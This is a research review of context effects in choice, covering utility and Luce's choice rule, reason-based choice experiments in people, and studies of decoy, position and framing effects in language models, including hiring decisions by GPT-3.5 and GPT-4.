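# Reason-based choice and context effects in language-model decisions

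## What consistent choice requires, and how a language model's choices are measured

A context effect is a change in choice caused by the set of options, their wording, their order or the form of the answer, when the options' own merits stay the same. Psychologists and economists have studied these effects in people for decades. One explanation is reason-based choice, in which people look for reasons for and against the options instead of working out an overall value for each. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make choices for people, and many write out reasons before they answer. Researchers don't yet know how far the models show the same effects, or whether the written reasoning weakens or strengthens them.

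In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) which of two paint colours was best for a child's room, showing them each pair in both orders. With randomness set to its minimum, each model chose the colour in the same position at least 98% of the time within any group of similarly suitable colours. Reversing the order therefore nearly always reversed the choice.

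### Utility and the four invariances

Calling that flip inconsistent requires a standard, and the usual one is a utility function. It gives every option a number, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the chooser likes A at least as much as B. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) start their review of human choice, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, from this definition. The numbers need not stand for pleasure or money, and the definition doesn't require the chooser to like any particular thing. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that any complete ranking of a finite list yields such a function.

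For gambles the standard theory goes further. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its worth to the chooser. Expected value is the same sum taken over the money amounts themselves. The two can disagree about which gamble to take. Suppose the worth of a sum of money to some chooser is its square root, so that $400 is worth twice as much as $100 and not four times as much:

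| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $100 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing | $400 with probability 0.25, otherwise nothing |
| Expected value | 0.8 × 100 = $80 | 0.25 × 400 = $100 |
| Expected utility | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.25 × 20 = 5 |
| Sure amount of equal worth | $64 | $25 |

This chooser takes A, while a risk-neutral chooser, for whom each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, takes B. Neither is making a mistake, so a model that passes up the higher expected value is not necessarily irrational and may just be risk averse. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, represent risk aversion with a single number, β. They score an investment as its expected return minus β times the average of its squared return. At β = 0 only expected return counts, and a positive β penalises risk.

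A chooser with one fixed ranking takes whichever available option stands highest in it. Anything that does not enter the ranking should make no difference, and that covers four kinds of change:

- An added option: someone who prefers a 6-pound laptop with a 15-inch screen to a 3-pound laptop with a 13-inch screen should still prefer it when the shop adds a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch screen.
- The wording: "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" should sell the same headphones equally well.
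- The order: the better colour for the child's room should be the better colour whether it comes first or second.
- The way of answering: someone who chooses gamble A over gamble B should not then put a higher price on B.

The laptop example comes from Rieskamp and colleagues, and the headphone sentences come from *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), an audit of AI shopping assistants. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) treats invariance to equivalent descriptions and equivalent ways of asking as a basic tenet of rational choice theory. The last row of the table shows why the list includes pricing. The chooser's utilities fix the prices of the gambles at $64 and $25, so the prices must rank the gambles in the same order as the choice does.

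These four demands are much weaker than those of expected utility. Someone who always takes the gamble with the largest prize, however unlikely that prize is, satisfies all of them. But except when options are tied, a chooser who violates any of the four cannot be maximising the expected value of any fixed utility function.

This holds only if the change carries no information. Buecheler and colleagues separate sentences such as "Recommended by audio experts", which may tell a buyer something about the product, from sentences that restate the same numbers in another form. Only the restatements isolate the effect of presentation.

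### Conditions on choice probabilities

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, and nor do language models. Theorists therefore restate the conditions for probabilities. Write P(A | S) for the probability of choosing A when the set of options is S. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that every option i has a fixed positive strength v_i, and that

P(i | S) = v_i / Σ v_j, with the sum running over all options j in S.

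If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, the chooser takes A 60% of the time and B 40%. An added option C with strength 5 cuts these to 30% and 20%, and C gets the other half. The odds of A against B stay at 3 to 2. That constancy is independence of irrelevant alternatives:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | {A, B}) / P(B | {A, B}), for every set S that contains both.

Regularity asks for less. If the set X contains everything in Y and something more, then

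P(A | Y) ≥ P(A | X).

Adding an option may take choices from A but may never give it any. Luce's rule guarantees this, since a new option adds a positive amount to the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. The reverse does not hold. If the shares go from 60 and 40 to 30, 35 and 35, both old options have lost choices, so regularity survives, but A now trails B and independence has failed. If they go from 60 and 40 to 45, 50 and 5, then B has gained from the arrival of an option that almost nobody wants, and both conditions fail. (Rieskamp and colleagues also discuss a looser kind of independence, on which only the order of A and B has to survive. Regularity and that looser condition do not imply each other, so regularity is the weaker condition only next to Luce's version with fixed odds.)

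A sensible person's choices can violate independence. Suppose a traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus the other half, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's rule gives each option a third of the trips, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. A sensible traveller would still drive half the time and split the bus trips between the two buses, which changes the odds of car against blue bus from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 and so violates independence. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) builds a test on this contrast by adding a paraphrase of one option and checking whether it draws choices from that option alone or from its rival too.

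A failure of regularity is harder to explain as random variation in taste. In random-utility theories, the utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the chooser takes whichever option has the highest utility at the time. If this variation does not depend on what else is in the set, adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. So however large the variation, B can gain only if the utilities depend on which options are in the set.

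Economists usually write v_i as exp(u_i), which turns Luce's rule into the multinomial logit model. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let each option's utility depend on the choice set, splitting it into an intrinsic part and a contribution from the other options present. A decoy effect is then a positive contribution from a dominated option to the utility of the option that dominates it, and a similarity effect is a negative contribution from a similar option. With no limit on the extra terms, this form can reproduce any pattern of choice probabilities, so the test of consistency is whether those terms are zero, not how well the model fits.

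### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Developers first train the network to predict ordinary text. They then train it on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. The resulting conversational model answers a question, whereas the untuned network might continue with another question. A conversational model can answer immediately or first write intermediate steps, called its chain-of-thought. A reasoning model has been trained further to write a long chain-of-thought before it answers.

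The same product can supply both kinds. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), for instance, includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both with and without extended thinking. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* cautions that a provider's reasoning setting may change several things at once, including the length of the visible answer, so comparing the two versions may not isolate the effect of reasoning.

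Before each draw the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. Call it z_i. The usual rule for turning scores into probabilities is

P(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Near zero, the highest-scoring token wins almost every time. This is Luce's rule again, with exp(z_i / τ) as the strength, and Buchanan and Foster point out that it is also exactly a random-utility model. It does not follow that language models satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule fixes the odds between tokens within one prompt. Adding an option changes the prompt, and the network then computes all the scores afresh.

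If researchers can see a model's token scores, they can measure its choice probabilities by asking for a one-letter answer and reading off the probabilities of "A" and "B". Otherwise, they send the same prompt many times and count the answers. Reading the probabilities takes less compute and avoids sampling error, but *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) favors counting on the ground that a chat model's token probabilities may not stay calibrated after its later training. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning it writes may almost determine its answer, and another run might produce different reasoning. Its choice probability is an average over all the reasoning it could have written, so in practice researchers estimate it by sampling whole responses.

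Counting a model's answers can't distinguish between very strong preferences when the sample is small. *Online LLM Personalization* draws four answers per prompt and adds half a count to each side to avoid infinite odds. If all four answers agree, the odds are 4.5 to 0.5, a probability of 90%, and the estimate can't go higher however strong the preference is.

Small samples can also produce differences by chance. Suppose a model picks A in 50 of 100 calls under one wording and in 57 of 100 under another. Each share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and their difference has one of about 7, so a gap this large could easily occur even if the wording has no effect. With 1,000 calls per wording, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.2 points, and the same gap would be unlikely to occur by chance. The result would still apply to only one pair of options in one prompt,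 which is why Buecheler and colleagues compute their uncertainty by resampling product pairs.

Averaging the absolute sizes of the shifts makes the problem worse, because noise inflates absolute differences and does not cancel out. Rajput and colleagues correct for this by running every option set twice. They square the shift between the two sets, then subtract half the sum of the squared differences between identical repeats. If the noise is independent from call to call, the result equals, on average, the square of the systematic shift. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) use a similar method for people in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*. They treat a person's answers to a repeated problem within one block of trials as a single true preference plus random error, so a changed answer does not automatically count as a changed preference. A systematic shift does not have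 to reverse the majority choice. LeBoeuf and Shafir, for example, count a move from 81% to 54% as a framing effect.

### Leaning towards a position

For two options, the logistic choice rule that Buchanan and Foster use, with their term for position bias added, comes to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k(U_A − U_B) + a))).

U_A and U_B are the utilities. The number a is the lean towards A's position, and it changes sign when A moves to the other position. The number k is decisiveness, which *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) defines as how steeply a pair's odds rise with the gap between their scores. Lowering the temperature scales up both k and a.

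Yin and colleagues give an example in which the lean hides a preference. Option A has utility 5, B has 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. With no randomness, whichever option comes first wins, so each gets exactly half the choices over the two orders. Buecheler and colleagues warn against reading such a 50% share as indifference, since a model that always picks the first option also produces it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that always picking one position is how a model expresses indifference when the question forces a choice. Both can be right about different pairs, but in this example B is better, and adding some randomness reveals the preference. With k = 10, the lean is 2 on the scale of the formula, and A wins 73% of the time from first place and 5% from second, or about 39% overall.

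The 39% still understates that preference. The log-odds of A are +1 when it is listed first and −3 when it is listed second. Averaging them cancels the lean toward the first position and gives −1, which corresponds to a 27% share for A. Buchanan and Foster correct for position on the log-odds scale by presenting each menu a second time with the labels swapped. Models can also favor particular labels, so *Multiple latent orderings* assigns labels at random.

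Decisiveness complicates comparisons between models. If a model starts indifferent and has no lean, a change of wording that adds 0.5 to the utility of A raises the share of A from 50% to 62% at k = 1, and to 88% at k = 4. The shift in utility is the same, but the second model looks about three times as easily swayed. When one option is already far ahead, a more decisive model can look less easily swayed, because it already chooses that option nearly 100% of the time and its share barely changes. So if reasoning before the answer makes a model more decisive, its context effects can seem to grow or shrink even though the shift in utility stays the same. Separating decisiveness from shifts in utility requires pairs of options with a range of known utility gaps. The slope of the log-odds against the gap then gives k, and the log-odds at a gap of zero gives a.

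## How choosing by reasons produces context effects in people

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) offers one explanation for a wide range of shifts in people's choices. It proposes that people settle a hard choice once they have a good enough reason to take one option or turn another down. The other options on offer, the wording and the question itself all affect which reasons come to mind, so changing any of them can change what someone chooses, even if each original option stays the same.

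A "reason" is anything that influences the decision, whether or not the person can name it. Shafir and colleagues admitted that this makes the idea vague, since almost any decision looks reasonable after the fact. Asking people for their reasons doesn't solve this, because people sometimes don't know what influenced them and give a spurious explanation. So the useful evidence comes from choices that the theory predicts in advance and that a person with fixed values would not make.

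### Choosing, rejecting and putting off

In a 1975 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to make two gift packages equally attractive. One held $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book. The other held a $32 coupon book plus an amount of cash that each person filled in, say $10, to make the two equal. A week later the same people had to pick one, and 88% picked the package that was better on whichever component, cash or coupons, they considered more important. If the packages were worth the same to them, neither should have had an advantage. But being better on the more important component is an easy reason to give for a choice, and that was enough to decide between packages they had made equal.

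Shafir then compared choosing with rejecting. He asked 170 people to imagine deciding a custody case between two parents. Parent A was average in income, health and working hours, and had a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had a good income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Half the people said which parent should get custody, and 64% of them awarded it to B. The other half said which parent should not get it, and 55% of them denied it to B. Denying one parent custody means awarding it to the other, so B's two figures should total 100%, but they total 119%. On the reason-based account, people look for good features when they choose and bad features when they reject, and Parent B has more of both.

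The same thing happened with two holiday resorts. When asked which they preferred, 67% of people chose a resort with gorgeous beaches, very cold water and no nightlife over an average one, yet 48% cancelled it when they had to give up one of two reservations. But in both experiments, people may simply have been less decisive when they had to reject something, since the 55% and the 48% are each within about one standard error of an even split.

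An experiment by Tversky and Shafir is harder to explain that way. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day, but they could pay $5 to keep it open one more day.

| | Passed | Failed | Result not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Don't buy | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

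A student who has passed can treat the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can treat it as a consolation. A student who doesn't know the result has no definite reason to go, even though either result would supply one. Of the students who didn't know, 61% were willing to pay to learn the result before deciding. The result would have changed the decision for far fewer, because when another 123 students answered both the pass and the fail versions, only about a third chose differently in the two.

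A follow-up tested whether people turn down a gamble because they are uncertain or because they lack a clear reason to accept. Students imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now play it again. After a win 69% accepted, and after a loss 59% did, but only 36% accepted when they didn't yet know how the first round had gone. Tversky and Shafir then added $400 to both outcomes of the first round, so that students would stay ahead even if they lost the second. Now 75% accepted after the better outcome, 69% after the worse one and 73% without knowing. The students were just as uncertain as before, but the guarantee of staying ahead gave them the same reason to play after either outcome, and the drop in acceptance disappeared. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the choices depended on reasons.

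People also put off a choice when they have good reasons on both sides. Tversky and Shafir described a one-day sale with a popular Sony CD player for $99. Of the people who saw only this offer, 66% would buy the player and 34% would wait and learn more. When the shop also had a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% waited. Adding the Aiwa increased the share who waited, which violates regularity if waiting counts as an option. A third group saw the Sony beside an inferior Aiwa at $105. Only 24% of them waited, so adding a second player does not always make more people wait.

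People might have inferred something from the added player about their chance of finding other bargains. To rule this out, Tversky and Shafir ran a version with real goods and no option to wait. They let students who had earned $1.50 swap it for a metal pen, and 75% did. When students could swap it for either that pen or a pair of plastic pens, only 47% swapped.

Even a reason in favour of an option can make people less likely to choose it if the reason doesn't apply to them. Simonson and colleagues showed business students an earlier respondent's choice of Northwestern University over UCLA. When the questionnaire gave no reason for that choice, 43% of the students chose Northwestern. When the reason given was that the respondent had many relatives near Chicago, 23% did.

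### A rule that favours decoys' targets and middle options

The attraction and compromise effects fit the same account. A dominated option gives people an argument for the option that beats it, and an extreme option turns its neighbour into a compromise that is easier to defend. Shafir and colleagues illustrate both with experiments that Simonson and Tversky published in 1992:

| Original choice | Added option | Share of the favoured option |
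|---|---|---|
| $6 or an elegant Cross pen | A less attractive pen | Cross pen: 36% to 46% |
| $110 Emerson or $180 Panasonic microwave | A $200 Panasonic with a smaller discount | $180 Panasonic: 43% to 60% |
| $170 or $240 Minolta camera | A $470 Minolta | $240 camera: 50% to 57% |

The evidence against regularity here is uneven. The microwave result is significant at the 5% level, but the pen result only at the 10% level, and the $240 camera's rise from 50% to 57%, in groups of about 110 people, could easily be chance. The cameras are much better evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives. The $170 camera's share fell from 50% to about 21%, so the odds of choosing the $240 camera over it rose from even to about 2.7 to 1. An ordinary similarity effect would have lowered those odds, because the $470 camera resembles the $240 one more. People had also seen all the cameras beforehand,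 so the added one gave them no new information.

De Clippel and Eliaz (2012) turned this account into a precise rule in *Reason-based choice*. They treat a person with two criteria, such as price and quality, as two bargainers who each rank the options on one criterion and look for a compromise. An option's score on each criterion is the number of available options it beats on that criterion. The person chooses the option whose lower of the two scores is highest.

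Suppose x is better than y on the first criterion and y is better than x on the second. Each cell below gives the scores on the two criteria, followed by the lower one:

| Options available | x | y | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y only | 1 and 0: **0** | 0 and 1: **0** | |
| Plus a decoy that only x dominates | 2 and 1: **1** | 0 and 2: **0** | 1 and 0: **0** |
| Plus an extreme option that puts x in the middle | 1 and 1: **1** | 0 and 2: **0** | 2 and 0: **0** |
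| Plus a decoy that both x and y dominate | 2 and 1: **1** | 1 and 2: **1** | 0 and 0: **0** |

With two options, the scores tie at 0. Adding the decoy raises x's score because x now beats another option on its weak criterion, and adding the extreme option does the same. Neither raises y's score, because y is still last on its own weak criterion. A decoy that is worse than both original options raises their scores equally, so they stay tied.

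A person can apply the rule more simply by checking whether one option is best on both criteria. If none is, they look for an option in the top two on both, then in the top three, and so on. The rule has to use the lower of each option's two scores to produce the compromise effect. If the person added the scores instead, x would still win when its decoy is present, by 3 points to 2, but all three options would tie at 2 in the compromise case.

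Someone who follows this rule applies one fixed procedure and never picks a dominated option, yet violates independence in both cases. If they split their choices evenly when x and y tie, x's share rises from 50% to 100%, which also violates regularity. These violations follow from the rule rather than from carelessness, so checking the arithmetic more carefully would not prevent them.

The rule is too simple to describe people's choices well. It uses only rankings, so it ignores how much better one option is than another, and it treats both criteria as equally important. It also assumes that no two options tie on a criterion, but many experimental decoys match their target on one attribute. The rule works for these decoys only if the target also counts as ahead on that attribute. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that their rule is the only one that meets a set of basic requirements and five further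 conditions, but two of the five are general versions of the attraction and compromise effects. The proof therefore shows that one simple rule can produce both effects, but it doesn't show whether people use that rule.

### Where decoys fail

The attraction effect is less dependable than these examples suggest. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. The decoys included a mouldy orange, a hotel room with worse decor at the same price and half-strength grape Kool-Aid. The share of people choosing the option the decoy was meant to favour fell in 14 of the 19 studies and rose in three, by at most 5 percentage points. Adding the half-strength Kool-Aid cut the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. Some of these falls occurred simply because the decoy took a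 few choices, but there was no sign of an attraction effect.

Frederick and colleagues then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented them. In one study, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy offering a 28% chance of $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. People could read the wheels, since another group's estimates of the 73% and 28% probabilities averaged 71% and 28%. Frederick and colleagues also reproduced an earlier decoy effect using numerical quality ratings and verbal descriptions, but the effect vanished when they removed the ratings. They failed to replicate two of Simonson and Tversky's studies.

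One possible reason numbers matter is that they make trade-offs easy to compare. Suppose three cars cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000 and get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second look like a good deal. People can't do this calculation with a quality that isn't given as a number, such as the taste of a drink.

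Other researchers also had trouble producing the attraction effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that only 11 of 91 attempts, across 23 kinds of product, worked reliably. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect smaller. The effect may not require numerals, however. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) separates visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the volume of a bottle, from those they don't, such as its colour. Amounts produced robust attraction effects in more than 4,800 people, and the other attributes produced the reverse effect in about 6,000.

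Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, argue that the failed studies lacked real asymmetric dominance. A decoy should lose clearly to its target but not to the rival. They tested this by showing people pairs of shapes. With specially designed stars, people were 18 percentage points more accurate at telling the target from the decoy than at telling the rival from the decoy. With rectangles, the gap was 8.5 points. They then showed other people all three shapes at once. Among choices of either the target or the rival, the target got 53.7% with stars and 50.0% with rectangles. (Since these trials always included a decoy, the star result counts against independence but doesn't show a failure of regularity.)

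The argument fits a 2021 study by Trendl and colleagues, which used films as the options and found no attraction effect. People had rated its decoys at least three points below both the target and the rival on a seven-point scale. This matches the last row of the scoring table, where the decoy helps both options equally. Many of the decoys in the 19 studies also seem worse than both options. For example, someone choosing between an apple and an orange would presumably take either over a mouldy orange.

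But this explanation doesn't easily account for the gambles. The $30 gamble was worse than the $33 gamble in the same way whether people saw numbers or wheels, yet only the numbers produced an effect. To explain this, Rath and colleagues would have to show that numbers made the decoy lose more clearly to its target than to the rival. In their shape experiments, people judged area for rectangles but the amount of sand needed to complete a square for stars, so something other than dominance may explain the difference. They also did not test films or other everyday options with properly asymmetric decoys.

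The attraction effect therefore seems real when people compare options by numerical amounts, and doubtful otherwise. Even with gambles, *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found a smaller effect than earlier work had reported, and it varied widely between people. A language model reading a list of prices and ratings is in much the same position as the people who saw numbers, so its choices are best compared with theirs.

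### What having to give reasons should do

If people pick the option with the best reasons, expecting to defend the choice should make those reasons count for more. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested this on 372 marketing students. Some made their choices confidentially. The others put their names on their answers and were told that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification.

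Students chose between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. With only these two options, 31% of all the students took the cheaper beer. Adding a $2.20 decoy rated 65, which only the cheaper beer dominates, raised this share to 43%. Adding a $3.10 decoy rated 75 instead, which only the more expensive beer dominates, lowered it to 19%. Across the beers and a similar set of cars, an option's share was on average about 24 percentage points higher with the decoy it dominated than with the decoy its rival dominated when choices were confidential, and about 41 points higher when students expected to justify their choices.

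Simonson also fitted a logit model that controlled for how important each student had said the attributes were. Dominating another option multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 in the confidential group and by about 5 in the other group. The compromise effect was almost the same in both groups, with being in the middle multiplying the odds by about 1.9 in one and 2.0 in the other. A pilot study had found a difference between the groups for both effects, and so did the main study among students at Simonson's own university, where the instructions seem to have had more force.

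The students who expected to justify themselves probably weren't just more decisive about everything, since greater decisiveness should have magnified the compromise effect as well. Another 100 students predicted how the class would react to each choice, and their answers suggest a better explanation. They expected less criticism both for an option that dominates another and for a middle option, but they thought only the dominating option was easier to justify, and some called people who always pick the middle "wishy washy".

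In a final study, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. One had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, and began by picking the closest shop. The student then noticed that a third shop was both nearer and better stocked than a second one, and switched to the third. Students who chose a dominating option like this without first saying that one attribute mattered more tended to talk for longer and to mention both its advantages and its disadvantages. Only 39% of these choices matched the importance ratings the students had given earlier, against more than 80% of the rest. Talking may not have caused the mismatch, since a student who finds a choice difficult will probably both talk longer and be easier to sway. But the longer talking is some evidence against the idea that people favour dominating options to avoid thinking.

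These results lead to two opposite predictions about a chooser that writes out its reasons, as a language model does in its chain-of-thought:

- If the context supplies the reasons, having to state them should strengthen context effects. The writer looks for something to say, and "this one is clearly better than that one" is ready to hand.
- If context effects come from hasty intuition, deliberation should weaken them. The writer has time to notice that the decoy is irrelevant, or that two descriptions mean the same thing.

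Research on people gives some support to each prediction. Besides Simonson's results, Rath and colleagues cite findings that time pressure can shrink the attraction effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that haste causes it. In support of the other prediction, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who had to answer to an audience with unknown views thought in more complex ways, were less overconfident, and gave less undue weight to what they heard first. Simonson replied that more complex thinking doesn't always lead to better decisions, because people also use it to guess what their audience will approve of.

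That reply raises a problem for applying the human results to written reasoning. Simonson's students expected an audience but did not have to write down their reasons before choosing. *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice* (Kivetz, 1999) suggests that expecting an audience and stating reasons can have opposing effects. Someone deciding silently may avoid a luxury because it is hard to justify, while someone with a chance to explain may feel free to buy it. This was a conjecture, but if it is right, stating reasons can change which option people choose even without a decoy.

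The effect of deliberation may also depend on which reasons people find. Shafir and colleagues count the rules of rational choice among these reasons, and say that people tend to follow a rule once they see that it applies. A student who thinks through the Hawaii problem may realise that she would go whether she passed or failed, which gives her a good reason to buy the holiday now. But thinking through the choice among three beers may show her only that one of them is better than another. Deliberation could therefore remove the context effect in the Hawaii problem and strengthen the one in the beer problem.

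## Decoys and other added options

Language models show the attraction effect in some experiments but not others. The best evidence for it comes from models that had to answer with a single letter, and a later study with newly written products found no effect. There is much stronger evidence that adding options of any kind changes a model's odds. There seems to be no published experiment on whether reasoning before answering changes a decoy's influence.

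An attraction effect is easy to confuse with other effects of adding an option. Suppose the original options are x and y, and the decoy is an inferior version of x. Adding the decoy also changes the positions and labels of x and y, which can strongly affect the model's choice. When DeepSeek R1 chose among three products in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), being listed first reduced a product's chance of being chosen by 37 percentage points. A third option may also make the model more or less decisive between x and y.

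The cleanest comparison therefore always has three options and moves only the decoy, from just below x to just below y. If there is an attraction effect, x does better against y when the decoy is below x. If there is a similarity effect, x does worse, because the added option takes choices from whichever option it resembles. The comparison still needs to be run with every order of the options and with repeats of identical prompts.

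### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Each model chose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, described only by price and quality rating. The researchers then added a decoy dominated by one of the options, called the target. The decoy was 25% or 50% more expensive than the target, rated 10 to 20 points lower, or both. Their score is the share of prompts in which the model picks the target with the decoy present minus the share without it, so a positive score violates regularity.

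| Models compared | Target | Score before tuning | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci and DaVinci-003 | More expensive option | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| | Cheaper option | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | More expensive option | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| | Cheaper option | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B and its Instruct version | More expensive option | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| | Cheaper option | −0.05 | −0.03 |

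Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies the bias. For decoys, the table only partly supports this, because just three of the six scores are positive after tuning.

The untuned DaVinci almost always picked whichever option came last. Averaged over all orders, a model that always does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores −0.17 whatever the options are. DaVinci's scores of −0.15 and −0.17 are about what this pattern would produce. A model that ignores prices and ratings can't show an attraction effect, so DaVinci's scores may have risen after tuning partly because it had started to use them.

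Flan-T5's −0.18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, the model picked the more expensive option nearly 100% of the time, so adding a decoy could hardly raise that share. With a decoy present, the model sometimes picked the decoy, even though it was worse than the target. This is an error rather than the kind of context effect people show.

GPT-4 showed the largest effect, with a score of 0.38 when the target was the more expensive option and 0.05 when it was the cheaper one. These figures come from prompts that began with an unrelated example choice, because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose without one. A score of 0.38 need not mean a strong influence, because Itzhak and colleagues took a tuned model's most probable answer to each prompt, and a small change in the probabilities can reverse a close choice.

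### A map of decoys in hiring

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the role of a recruiter. For a nursing job, the prompt listed clinical decision-making and patient care as equally important requirements. One candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the other had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, which is worse than the first candidate in both skills but better than the second in patient care. Two of the six jobs tested replaced one of the experience figures with a degree.

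Valkanova and Yordanov read the probability of each letter directly for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, they drew 100 answers for each of the six possible orders of the candidates. The decoy raised the target's share for every job with both models, except for mechanical engineer with GPT-4. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4.

They then moved the added candidate to every combination of qualifications. If the newcomer was better than one of the original candidates, they made it a "phantom" by saying that it had no work permit and so could not get the job. The table gives an example of each kind of position for a target with 3 and 6 years and a rival with 6 and 3:

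| Added candidate | Example (years) | Effect on the target's share |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target only | 2 and 5 | Rises |
| Worse than the rival only | 5 and 2 | Falls |
| Worse than both | 2 and 2 | Changes little |
| Phantom, better than the target only | 4 and 7 | Often rises, but less consistently |
| More extreme, with the target in the middle | 1 and 8 | Rises in GPT-4, less clearly in GPT-3.5 |

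The first two rows show the comparison described above, in which both cases have three candidates and only the decoy's position changes. The effect moves with the decoy, which neither the extra line of text nor a fixed preference for one candidate can explain. A similarity effect would also have gone in the opposite direction. The map is therefore better evidence of attraction than the original comparison between two candidates and three. The last row shows the compromise effect. GPT-4's target share also fell markedly when the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, though a good new candidate can draw choices from the others without violating any principle of rational choice.

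Most of the map fits the idea that beating another option is a reason to choose something. A decoy worse than both candidates gives the same reason to choose either one, and it had little influence. Phantoms are harder to explain this way, because a candidate with 4 and 7 years makes the target second best, which should count against the target. Perhaps seeing two candidates with a lot of patient care makes patient care look like the quality that matters. But an ordinary decoy with 2 and 5 years would have the same effect, so the ordinary decoy effect may not depend on dominance either.

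Which decoy worked best depended on how the prompt described the qualifications. When the prompt gave two experience figures, the effect was strongest if the decoy was worse than the target on both. When it included a degree, the effect was strongest if the decoy had the same degree as the target. This accounts for the mechanical engineer result, where the target had a PhD and the original decoy had a master's. GPT-4 showed an effect once the decoy also had a PhD.

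The candidates' gender also mattered, although Valkanova and Yordanov indicated it only with "his" and "her". In GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target significantly more when the two had the same gender. For two of the jobs, a male decoy even lowered the chances of a female target who was better than him on both qualifications. GPT-4 showed no significant pattern overall. For three of its six jobs, the decoy's gender made no difference, and for the other three, the decoy worked better when its gender matched both the target's gender and the job's gender stereotype. A pronoun doesn't affect whether the target dominates the decoy, so GPT-3.5 seems to have responded partly to how similar the two candidates were.

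Both models also had strong position biases. In one order of the nursing candidates, GPT-4 almost never chose the target without the decoy and almost always chose it with the decoy. Its average decoy effect may therefore be larger partly because it chose more decisively.

Valkanova and Yordanov tried to remove the decoy effect by warning the models about it. The warning explained the effect, gave an example, and advised the recruiter to settle the criteria first, compare candidates in pairs, ignore dominated or unavailable ones, and take time over the decision. On average, the warning made no significant difference. For GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, and slightly increased it for the other jobs. With only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no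 significant difference.

The warning's failure is weak evidence about deliberation, because the prompt still required a single-letter answer. With only one token to answer in, the model couldn't take its time or write out the comparisons that the warning recommended.

### Unfamiliar products and imitated shoppers

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects. Repulsion is the reverse of attraction, in which an inferior option drives choices away from the option that dominates it. They report all four effects, though the maps of where decoys produce each one differ somewhat from the human maps. A model can show both attraction and repulsion only with decoys in different places, so the finding is informative only if those places match the ones where people show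 each effect. The published abstract describes the match as qualitative and gives no effect sizes.

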